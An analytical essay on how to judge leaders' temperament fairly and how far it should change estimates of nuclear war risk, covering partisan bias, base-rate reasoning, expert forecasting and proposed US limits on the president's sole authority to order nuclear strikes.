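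Judging leaders fairly means asking the same questions about each of them, though the answers may differ. Jarrett (2016) describes a study by Beth Visser and colleagues in which ten personality experts rated Clinton and Trump on the same 100 items. The experts rated both candidates low on honesty and humility, but a low rating for only one of them would also have been fair if the evidence supported it.

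### Trying the remedies on Johnson and Nixon

Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, and Nixon, a Republican, are a good pair for testing ways to reduce bias. Both had fierce tempers, waged war in Vietnam and recorded many of their private conversations.

The simplest remedy is to choose the criteria before looking at the record. One criterion might be whether the president ordered an attack on the day a provocation was first reported. On 4 August 1964 Johnson received reports that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The commander at sea soon advised that many of the reports looked doubtful, but Johnson's advisers assured him that the attack was real, and he announced air strikes on television that night. Historians now think the attack almost certainly never happened. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 men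 aboard. Nixon considered bombing a North Korean airfield but decided against it after several days, so he does better on this criterion.

Another criterion might be how each man talked about nuclear weapons in private. In February 1968 Johnson learned that his commanders were preparing to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam, and had the planning stopped. In April 1972 Nixon told Kissinger that he would "rather use the nuclear bomb" than accept a more limited option, and when Kissinger objected, told him to think big. Nixon did not pursue the idea and may not have meant it, but Johnson does better on this criterion. A Republican who already knew the record could choose the first criterion and a Democrat the second, and each could apply it honestly. Fixing the criteria beforehand prevents this only if nobody yet knows which leader they will favor, which is easier to ensure for future candidates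 than for past presidents.

Masking hides the leader's identity from raters. An editor could remove names, places and dates from transcripts of both presidents' calls before people rate how well each speaker listened to objections. *Of preferences and priors* describes four studies, with 4,010 participants, that compared blinded and unblinded judgments of politically relevant research. The title of Celniker's (2022) *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* indicates that masking can both expose bias and reduce it. A president is harder to mask than a scientific study, because any historian would recognize Nixon's exchange with Kissinger, and an editor who removed enough to disguise it might also remove the references to the war that raters need to understand it. Researchers should therefore ask raters afterwards to guess the speaker's party, and check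 whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong.

Averaging scores from raters in both parties is fair only if their biases are equal and opposite. Publishing each party's scores separately is better because readers can then see what a leader's own party concedes. Today's raters are probably less partisan about Johnson and Nixon than raters in 1970 would have been, since many Democrats turned against Johnson over Vietnam and many Republicans stopped defending Nixon, but hindsight could still distort the scores they give now.

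Predictions can be used to test raters for partisan bias without the influence of hindsight. In January 1969 one rater might have put the chance that Nixon would answer an attack on an American plane with air strikes at 70 per cent, and another at 20 per cent. When North Korea shot down an American plane that April, Nixon ordered no strikes. Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives the first rater an error of 0.49 and the second 0.04. A single forecast can go wrong through bad luck, but over 30 or 40 of them, a rater who keeps exaggerating the recklessness of one party's presidents will have a larger average error. Each rater would have to make forecasts about presidents of both parties, since someone who expected Nixon to bomb North Korea might have expected the same of Johnson.

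## How far a judgement of temperament should change an estimate of nuclear risk

A rater whose forecasts about presidents of both parties had proved accurate would have shown that she judges leaders fairly, but she would still have to decide how much a poor opinion of a leader's temperament should change her estimate of the risk of nuclear war. The seventh premise of the argument from temperament is that the difference in risk is large enough to act on, by voting differently or by supporting limits on sole authority.

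### What a warning is worth

Suppose that one leader in 100 would give a reckless nuclear order in a serious crisis. Suppose also that an assessment of temperament flags 80 per cent of those leaders as dangerous, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. All three numbers are invented. The table shows the results of assessing 1,000 leaders.

| | Would give a reckless order | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
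| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |

Only 8 of the 107 flagged leaders are reckless, so a flagged leader has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being reckless. For an unflagged leader, the chance is 2 in 893, or about 0.2 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table. The odds that a leader is reckless start at 1 to 99, and a reckless leader is eight times as likely as any other to be flagged, so the odds after a flag are 8 to 99, or about 7.5 per cent.

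A flagged leader will probably not order a reckless strike, since more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. The assessment still has value, because a flagged leader is over 30 times as likely to order such a strike as an unflagged one.

Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives an example with very similar numbers. One per cent of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 per cent of the cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has only about a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer, and David Eddy found that even physicians often get this wrong. People commonly confuse the probability of a sign given a condition with the probability of the condition given the sign, a mistake that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*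 examines in judgements of character. For example, most reckless leaders could be bad-tempered even though very few bad-tempered leaders are reckless.

### Predicting rare events

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test has to produce more correct decisions than people could make from the base rate alone, which is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. The invented assessment fails this standard, because someone who ignored it and called every leader safe would be right about 990 of the 1,000, while someone who relied on it would be right about 899. Meehl and Rosen complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell which tests met the standard. Rosen, in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, had already used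 suicide as an example to show how hard it is to predict any infrequent event.

Suicide is a good comparison because researchers have far more data on it than anyone will ever have on nuclear orders. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases. Between 6 and 17 per cent of the people whom the algorithms flagged went on to harm or kill themselves. How often a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate. If a test is ten times as likely to flag people who will harm themselves as people who won't, 66 per cent of its flags would be correct among recent self-harm patients, 16 per cent of whom harm themselves again within a year. If a test with the same accuracy were used to predict suicide in the general population, 0.1 per cent of its flags would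 be correct.

The algorithms in these studies were between 6.5 and 9.9 times as likely to flag people at risk as to flag others. The invented assessment of leaders, with a ratio of eight, is therefore assumed to be about as good. That assumption is generous, because the algorithms learned from thousands of real cases and there is no set of reckless nuclear orders to learn from.

Predictions also get worse as the period they cover gets shorter. In the model in *Suicide risk assessment*, predicting suicide among patients who have recently left a psychiatric hospital would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, but 4,600 or more over a single day, because so few of the patients die on any one day. Similarly, a claim that a president might act recklessly at some point in four years is easier to defend than a claim that he is about to do so this week, unless a crisis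 has already begun.

### Removing a leader and choosing one

Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already replied to criticism of this kind, arguing that nobody can call a test too weak without saying what decision it is for and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unnecessary telephone call, for example, does little harm. They cite an economic study of American primary care, which estimated that safety planning and telephone calls would be worth the cost even if only 0.8 per cent of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide.

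Evidence that is too weak to justify removing an elected president may still be strong enough to help a voter choose between two candidates. Removing a president does a great deal of harm if the flag is wrong, and in the invented example 99 out of 107 flags would be wrong. But a voter has to reject one candidate anyway. If the two are otherwise equally good, the voter loses nothing by preferring the unflagged one, and doing so reduces the chance of electing a reckless president from 7.5 to 0.2 per cent.

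Candidates usually differ in other ways too, so the size of the difference in risk matters. The estimate of 7.5 per cent for flagged leaders against 0.2 per cent for the others is probably too optimistic about what raters can detect. Suppose instead that readiness to give a reckless order follows a bell curve and has a correlation of only 0.2 with the trait that raters measure. If they flag the 10.7 per cent of leaders with the highest scores, the same share as before, the risk is about 2.2 per cent for flagged leaders and 0.9 per cent for the others. These risks apply only if a serious crisis happens. If the chance of such a crisis during a presidential term is one in ten, the risk is about 0.13 percentage points higher with a flagged candidate. A voter might reasonably accept that for a better policy toward Russia or China.

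### When dislike raises the flags

Raters who dislike a leader are likely to flag that leader too readily. Suppose 10 of 1,000 leaders are reckless, and such raters flag 90 per cent of the reckless leaders and 50 per cent of the rest. They will flag 9 reckless leaders and 495 others, so the chance that a flagged leader is reckless falls from 7.5 to about 1.8 per cent. Compared with the original assessment, these raters catch one more reckless leader and raise 396 more false alarms.

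Partisan raters would judge the other party's leaders differently from their own. Suppose these rates hold for the other party's leaders and the original rates for their own. The risk is then 1.8 per cent for a leader they flag from the other party, but still 7.5 per cent for one they flag from their own. Alarm about a president should therefore worry other people more when it comes from a member of the president's own party.

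### One wartime case

Nobody knows any of the inputs to these calculations. To find out what share of reckless leaders an assessment identifies, researchers would need a group of leaders who had given reckless nuclear orders. Only Truman has ordered the use of nuclear weapons in war, and historians still disagree about whether his decision was reckless. Historians' personality ratings would not have flagged Truman for narcissism, but they might well have flagged Kennedy, who held back in October 1962. Two cases are too few to judge the ratings, since even an excellent test sometimes misses one person and wrongly flags another.

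The base rate of reckless orders is just as uncertain. Suppose that 20 leaders have faced a serious nuclear crisis since 1945 and none has given a reckless order. Even if 14 per cent of leaders would give one, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 20 did. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 14 per cent. It is also unclear which leaders to count, since the rate could differ between American presidents, all rulers of nuclear states and only those who have faced a crisis.

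Uncertainty about the base rate affects the absolute risk much more than the comparison between leaders. With the original assessment, a flagged leader's risk would be 0.8 per cent if the base rate were 1 in 1,000, and about 30 per cent if it were 1 in 20. The flagged leader would be 36 times as risky as an unflagged one in the first case and 26 times in the second. A voter who doesn't know how dangerous leaders are in general can therefore still have good reason to prefer an unflagged candidate to a flagged one, provided the assessment really distinguishes between them.

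Near misses add some information because there have been more of them than nuclear attacks. Some reveal dangers that few people had considered, such as an exhausted submarine captain who cannot reach his superiors. They can also help a little in estimating the base rate. If there have been ten near misses and each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance that none would was 35 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 90 per cent. The fact that none did is mild evidence that the risk per near miss was closer to 1 per cent than to 10.

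Nobody can count near misses reliably, because governments keep some incidents secret and historians disagree about how close others came to disaster. A false alarm that officers correctly dismiss is evidence both that the equipment fails and that people catch the failure. In many of these incidents, officers rather than heads of government made the important decisions, so the incidents are of limited use for judging the temperament of heads of government.

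### How well experts judge

When the evidence is this thin, people often defer to experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics and checked which came true. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the forecasters were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually did worse than simple formulas that extrapolated from the past. Forecasters who appeared most in the media tended to do worse than less famous ones. "Hedgehogs", who explain events with a single theory, did worse than "foxes", who draw on several, and hedgehogs did especially badly when making long-term forecasts in their own fields. Someone who attributes everything a president does to narcissism is also relying on a single theory.

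Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people did even worse than the experts, so these results do not mean that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's. Simple extrapolation also has limits. A forecast that nobody will use a nuclear weapon in war next year would have been right every year since 1945, but it is useless for deciding what precautions to take.

National security officials are also too sure of themselves. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true about 57 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. Those who spent two minutes reading about this bias did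 better, but still scored worse on average than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. Officials presumably take more care over real decisions than over quick survey answers, but one who feels 90 per cent sure that a foreign leader is reckless should probably be much less sure.

A vivid story can make people more confident that an event will happen. McDermott describes a study by Scott Plous in which people thought a nuclear war that began with a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. The first can't be more likely, because the second includes it. A furious president ordering a strike in the middle of the night is also easy to imagine, so people may overestimate the likelihood of that too.

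### The argument from vast stakes

Some people would reply that weak evidence is enough when so many lives are at stake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people or more.
2. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small increase in the probability of an enormous harm matters a great deal.
3. One candidate's temperament would make nuclear war at least slightly more likely than the other's.
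4. No other difference between the candidates matters as much.
5. Voters should therefore choose the steadier candidate, even if they prefer the other's policies.

The first premise is true, and the second is hard to reject completely. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances of affecting very large numbers of people, with voting as one of his examples.

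The third and fourth premises need numbers. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent for each four-year presidential term. If a volatile president increases the risk by a tenth, and the war would kill 10 million people, expected deaths over one term rise by about 10,000 on the specialists' estimate and 2,000 on the superforecasters'.

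The "tenth" is invented, and multiplying it by 10 million deaths makes it look more precise than it is. The other inputs are not much more reliable. The middle half of the specialists' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent. In 1997 Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts and 23 non-experts how likely it was that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and their median answers were 29 and 30 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats disagreement among forecasters as a rough measure of how uncertain the forecasts are, and by that measure these are very uncertain.

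Avoiding numbers can be dangerous too. Williams and colleagues recall that the Joint Chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs landing a 30 per cent chance of success but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that success was likely. With a number, other people at least know what to dispute. A range may be better, since the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, raises the possibility that a judgment of probability can be indeterminate. A voter could work out the expected deaths if a leader's temperament adds nothing to the risk, adds a tenth, or adds a half. If she would vote the same way in all three cases, she doesn't need to know which is right.

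Another objection is that both volatile and steady presidents may pose small, speculative risks. A volatile president might start a war, but a steady one might tempt an opponent to go too far. People often disagree about whether a change would raise or lower nuclear risk. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, 8 per cent of specialists and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought that ending the American president's sole authority would increase the risk of catastrophe. About 15 per cent of participants thought that an accidental nuclear explosion would reduce that risk, because the shock might make governments act.

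Opposite risks cancel out only if they are equally likely and equally large. A voter might think the steadier candidate has a 60 per cent chance of reducing nuclear risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.02 points, a fifth of what it would be if she were certain he would reduce the risk. This is still a reason to prefer him, but other differences between the candidates can outweigh it more easily.

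Some of those differences also affect nuclear risk. The specialists put the chance of fighting between Russia and the United States by 2030 at 5 per cent, and thought such fighting would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. If the fighting itself would cause that increase, a policy that raised the chance of fighting to 10 per cent would raise the overall risk by about a tenth, as much as the volatile temperament in the example. Differences that have nothing to do with war can be just as large. The American government credits the AIDS program that George W. Bush began in 2003 with saving about 25 million lives. So the fourth premise is often false, and voters cannot know whether it is true without comparing the candidates' policies.

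Partisans can also easily abuse the argument. Almost anyone can claim that an opponent might start a nuclear war, and if even a tiny chance of war outweighs everything else, no evidence about the economy or health care could count in the opponent's favor. McDermott notes that people overestimate risks that are unfamiliar or especially dreadful, and that leaders use such fears to win support for wars. Campaigns can use the same fears to win votes. The argument could also seem to justify not just voting against a flagged president but having officers remove the president by force. But a struggle over who commanded the nuclear forces could be more dangerous than the president was.

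### Choices that cannot be undone

Expected harm also depends on whether someone can correct a mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for decisions about developing wild land. If a dam has an even chance of bringing a net benefit of 100 or a net loss of 80, building it now has an expected value of 10. If the government could wait a year and find out which result to expect, it would build only if the news was good, for an expected value of 50. Even if the delay reduced this value by 10, waiting would be worth 30 more than building immediately. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more.

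A decision to launch nuclear weapons meets all three conditions if better information is on its way, though waiting may do harm, as it does with the dam. A leader who is too impatient to wait loses the benefit of that information, even if he judges the current odds correctly. A calm leader may also be impatient and decide too quickly.

Voters and parties should also consider irreversibility when acting on doubts about a politician's temperament. A party gives up little by rejecting a candidate over such doubts in a primary, when several rivals share his policies. It gives up more once he is the nominee, and much more once he is president. Waiting to see how he behaves in office makes sense only if voters can learn about his temperament from something less than a catastrophe. A minor crisis might reveal it, but the first clear evidence that he is reckless could be an order to use nuclear weapons.

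## Limiting how much depends on one person's temperament

Some reformers want experts to examine leaders early, so that a reckless president is identified before a crisis. Others want to change the rules so that no one person can order the use of nuclear weapons. An examination helps only if the examiners judge correctly, whereas a rule that two people must agree also covers a president whose temperament nobody had questioned.

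### Examining presidents and candidates

Politicians in both American parties have proposed examinations. In 1994 Jimmy Carter called for doctors from outside the White House to help decide whether a president was able to serve. In 2023 Nikki Haley, a Republican candidate for president, proposed mental competency tests for politicians over 75, which would have covered both Biden and Trump.

Raskin's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026), is much more detailed. It would create the body that the Twenty-fifth Amendment allows Congress to put in the cabinet's place. Each party's leader in each house would choose two doctors, one of them a psychiatrist. The Democratic leaders would also choose four former senior officials, such as presidents or defense secretaries, and the Republican leaders another four. These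 16 members would elect a chair. The commission could examine a president only after both houses voted for an examination, and would then have 72 hours to begin. If the president refused to be examined, the members would have to take that into account.

Giving each party the same number of appointments does not guarantee a balanced commission. If some leaders made no appointments, the commission would go ahead with whatever members it had. A Republican boycott would leave only the eight members chosen by Democrats, and those members could elect the chair. But without this provision, either party could block the commission by refusing to appoint anyone.

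The vice president is the main protection against misuse. According to the Office of Rep. Jamie Raskin's *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, the vice president would take over only if he or she agreed with a majority of the commission that the president was unable to serve. A hostile Congress could not get around this requirement, but a vice president loyal to a failing president could also use it to block a Congress that was worried about the president's condition.

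Like the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the commission would be of little use against a healthy but dangerous president. Its members would decide whether illness, disability, alcohol, drugs or some other condition had left the president unable to do the job. Yet Raskin's reasons for introducing the bill included Trump's threats to destroy civilizations and his insults to the Pope.

Screening candidates before an election would avoid the upheaval of removing a president, but it could give the examiners even more power. In 2013 Iran's Guardian Council barred Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, from running again. The council's spokesman had suggested that a person who could work only a few hours a day should not hold high office. Rafsanjani was 78, but he had also fallen out with the supreme leader, who appoints half the council. In the United States, Congress probably cannot add to the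 constitutional qualifications for president, so candidates would have to volunteer for screening. Voters might punish those who refused, but in 2016 Trump broke with decades of custom by withholding his tax returns and still won.

People are less likely to design an examination to harm an opponent if they do not know who will be examined. Congress could delay Raskin's commission until after the 2028 election, when either party might hold the presidency. The current bill would put the first members in place within ten days of becoming law, and all 50 of its original cosponsors are Democrats.

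### Tests that are hard to fake

A calculating person could behave perfectly in a psychiatric interview. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann define malevolence as high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends), and their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They worry most about malevolent people with enough self-control to hide these traits while they rise to power. They therefore suggest research into measures that are hard to fake, such as brain imaging, which institutions could use to screen people for powerful positions.

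Malevolence is a different danger from a bad temper. A patient sadist might look ideal to voters worried about outbursts, so a reliable test for malevolence would provide information that watching a candidate's public behavior does not.

No such test exists yet. Researchers have found average differences between the brains of people with and without psychopathic traits, but these may reveal little about one person. People can also interfere with a scan. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used brain imaging to identify every participant who was concealing information. After the researchers taught participants to make tiny finger and toe movements, the imaging identified only a third of those concealing information. Even if a candidate could not fake a better test, the people running it could still misreport the result.

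### Which orders each reform would stop

Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use, and that Congress and senior officials should try to prevent such use. Someone who disagrees about Trump could still want limits on a president's sole authority to order nuclear use, because a future president might be worse.

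Debates about these limits usually concern a first strike, in which a president uses nuclear weapons before anyone else has. But a president could also launch because of a false warning, or respond far too heavily to a real nuclear attack. The main reforms would affect these three kinds of launch order differently.

| Reform | First strike | Launch on a false warning | Excessive response to a real nuclear attack |
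|---|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary must certify a first strike | Stops it if the secretary refuses | No effect | No effect |
| Congress must authorize a first strike | Stops it unless Congress agrees | Unclear | No effect |
| President adopts a no-first-use policy | Stops it only while the president keeps to the policy | No effect | No effect |
| No launch before warheads explode | No effect | Stops it | Gives the president more time |
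| President must consult advisers | Might change the president's mind | Little time to help | Might change the president's mind |
| President rehearses the decision | Little effect on a determined president | Might prevent a mistake | Might prevent a mistake |

### A second official

Columbia professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2017 that two officials should have to certify a launch order. According to Whitlark's *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, the defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal.

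Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a simpler version. According to his office's summary of the bill, *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, the defense secretary alone would certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal. The rule would not apply to a response to a nuclear attack. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, on congress.wiki, reports that it would not apply after a declaration of war either, and that the secretary could certify a strike up to seven days in advance. Seven days is a long time in a regional war, because the enemy might offer to negotiate after the secretary has certified the strike.

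In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) writes that the defense secretary "will almost certainly be reachable during a crisis". That is probably true, but in January 2024 Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, spent three days in hospital before the White House found out. A workable rule would need to name deputies and require that they be told when they are in charge.

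A more serious weakness is that the secretary would not have to judge whether a legal strike was wise. The president's lawyers might also approve almost anything. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, expects the Trump administration's lawyers to do so. In Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, he points out that government lawyers accepted Trump's doubtful claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and relied on it to approve attacks on boats.

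Presidents choose their defense secretaries, often partly for loyalty, and can dismiss them. On 20 October 1973, Nixon's attorney general resigned rather than fire the Watergate special prosecutor, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. A president could similarly replace one defense secretary after another during a slow crisis, but each departure would take time and alert others to his aim, as the departures in 1973 did.

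If the president needed the defense secretary's consent to launch nuclear weapons, the secretary's temperament would matter too. An impulsive secretary could not start a nuclear war alone, because the secretary would have only a veto. That veto would have made no difference on 27 October 1962, when Kennedy was more cautious than many of his advisers. The rule would fail if the secretary was too eager to please, was as angry as the president about an attack on American troops, or believed the same false report as the president.

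Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all first-strike orders would be reckless, and that the secretary would refuse half of the reckless orders and a tenth of the justified ones. Out of 100 orders, the secretary would stop 25 reckless strikes and 5 justified ones. The veto would be worth having unless stopping a justified strike was more than five times as harmful as allowing a reckless one. A very loyal secretary might stop only 2 of the 50 reckless strikes and none of the justified ones, which would do a little good. The main harm in that case would be that the public might think the danger had gone.

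### Consent from Congress

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, first proposed a stronger limit while Obama was president. The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would ban spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so in practice the bill would be close to a complete ban.

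Under the bill, a strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or certain allies. It is unclear whether they could confirm this while enemy missiles were still in the air, or whether the president would have to wait for an explosion. Congress should decide which it means, because there will be no time to settle the question during a missile warning.

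The bill would no longer restrict the president once an enemy had used even one nuclear weapon. It does not require the target to be the country that attacked, so the senior officials who chose to strike Belarus in the war game under Obama would not have needed permission from Congress. Peters's bill also exempts responses to nuclear attack. Neither bill therefore covers a regional war in which an opponent has already used a nuclear weapon, the case that Chambers and colleagues thought most likely to call for a prompt decision.

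Opponents also doubt that Congress has the constitutional power to restrict a commander in chief in this way. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that the president's power rests partly on laws, including one that lets him have nuclear weapons delivered to the military. Congress passed that law, so it has a good argument that it can attach conditions. The courts have never settled the question.

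### Promising not to strike first

The United States has never had a no-first-use policy. China adopted one in 1964, and India has one with exceptions for chemical and biological attacks. Such a policy would be a weak check on an individual president, because that president or a successor could withdraw it. It also would not prevent a launch based on a false warning, since a president who believed that missiles were on their way would see launching as retaliation.

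The policy might still have some effect through military planning. If officers stopped preparing first strikes, a sudden order for one would seem abnormal, and the president might find no plan for it in the briefcase. But a determined president could order new plans if he had time.

Biden had favored a similar policy, under which the only purpose of nuclear weapons would be to deter nuclear attacks. But Kos and Gibbons report that his administration's 2022 review left American policy much as it had been under Obama. Presidents who dislike the idea of first use may still want to keep the option.

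### More time, advice and practice

To prevent a launch on a false warning, the United States could stop planning to fire its silo-based missiles before enemy warheads explode. It would then have to rely on submarines and bombers to retaliate after a real attack. Defenders of the present system reply that a president can already wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Retiring the silo-based missiles would remove much of the reason to hurry. *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (Garamendi, 2026) reports that Congress has instead consistently required presidents to keep at least 400 of them. More time to decide would not prevent a first strike, because a president who starts a nuclear war chooses when to do it.

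Daniel Post, who co-wrote *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, used to advise Strategic Command on nuclear strikes. In NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions*, he suggests that a president who is considering nuclear use without an urgent deadline should at least have to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. The president could still ignore their advice, so consultation would probably help more with a hasty or badly informed president than with a determined one. It seems to have helped Kennedy in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis.

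Rehearsal could help with the same problems. On 6 October 1977 Carter became the first president to take part in a nuclear war game, which simulated a missile attack on the United States. Kos and Gibbons think the exercise led him to reduce the number of people on the emergency calls. Reagan watched parts of an exercise in 1982 but did not play. Whitlark supports more training, but notes that presidents may avoid it because a leaked mistake would embarrass them. Practice could also do harm if presidents learned from it that the normal response to a warning is to choose a strike.

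A rehearsal would also be the closest thing to seeing how a leader behaves in a nuclear crisis. Advisers might learn more about a president's patience from three realistic exercises than from years of speeches, though a president who knew advisers were watching might act more patiently than usual. Voters would not see the results unless someone leaked them.

### The case for leaving the decision to one person

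Nearly everyone accepts that the president cannot wait for Congress when missiles are on their way. Whitlark argues that the president should not have to wait before a first strike either, because one person can act faster and more secretly than 535 members. For example, a declaration of war that authorized a nuclear strike on North Korea would warn its leader of the attack and give him a reason to fire his weapons before he lost them. Whitlark also doubts that such a divided Congress would approve a strike even with unlimited time. If enemies shared that doubt, they might take more risks, and allies who lost faith in American protection might build their own nuclear weapons.

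Defenders can also appeal to civilian control of the military. Truman reserved the decision for himself partly because he did not trust officers with it. Voters also choose the president but not the defense secretary. This would be a strong objection to giving a general a veto, but it is weaker against the defense secretary, a civilian whom the Senate must confirm. It does not apply to Congress, because voters elect its members too. A veto also would not let anyone launch a weapon against the president's wishes.

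The argument that getting a second person's agreement would take too long fails in a slow crisis. Eisenhower's administration discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea over several months, and Nixon could have waited a day in 1972 before deciding whether to use them in Vietnam. In 2026 Trump's threat to Iran's civilization came more than five weeks into the war. Getting the defense secretary's agreement would have taken very little of that time. The hardest case for reformers is a report that North Korea is about to fire a nuclear missile, which might leave minutes or hours to decide. The defense secretary should be on the call with the president anyway, but Congress could not act in time.

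The argument from credibility applies even when there is plenty of time, but it is much stronger against requiring consent from Congress than from a second official. Suppose an enemy is considering a conventional invasion of an American ally and, as in the earlier example of deterrence, any chance of nuclear retaliation above 10 per cent would deter it. If the enemy thinks the president would order a strike half the time, and that the defense secretary would agree to 90 per cent of such orders, the chance of retaliation is 45 per cent and the enemy is still deterred. If it thinks Congress would authorize only one such strike in ten, the chance falls to 5 per cent and nuclear weapons no longer deter the invasion, though American conventional forces still might.

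The change with the strongest case is therefore to require a second official's consent to a first strike, with named deputies and an exception for an incoming attack. This would reduce speed and credibility only a little. It might also achieve little under a president who had filled the government with loyalists. Congressional consent would be harder for such a president to get around but would weaken deterrence more.

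### Where the law and policy stand at the end of 2026

None of these limits is law. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists seven sponsors for Markey's bill, none of them Republican. In March 2026 it showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee in January 2025. Lieu's House version was also still in committee in May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. In April 2026, two days after Trump's threat to Iran, Rep. Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico Democrat, announced his support for Peters's bill in his office's *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026). Raskin introduced his bill five days later. The bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

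The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, describes hearings and proposals on arms control and crisis communication, but none that would change who can order a strike. On the same day, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement does not limit any leader's authority to launch.

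A president could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to end the war with Iran (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war continued. A binding limit on nuclear use would need far more votes than that resolution received, or a president willing to sign it.

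The Trump administration is moving in the other direction. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes testimony by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, that the administration was "increasing options available to the President" for a nuclear crisis. Having a smaller option might keep a president from ordering an enormous strike, but it might also tempt a president who would otherwise have refused to use nuclear weapons at all.

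In a 2023 survey that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Biden was president then, so the discomfort was not only a reaction to Trump. In 2021, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sean Hannity inadvertently raised a real problem* (2021), 31 members of Congress had asked Biden to limit his own authority. Markey and Lieu had already introduced their bill under both Obama and Trump, but Hannity, a conservative television host, told viewers that the request reflected doubts about Biden's mind because Democrats had not proposed such a thing under Trump. Without waiting for Congress, Biden could have ordered the military to require a second official's consent, though a successor could have canceled the order. In 2024 his administration's nuclear guidance instead reaffirmed that the president alone decides.
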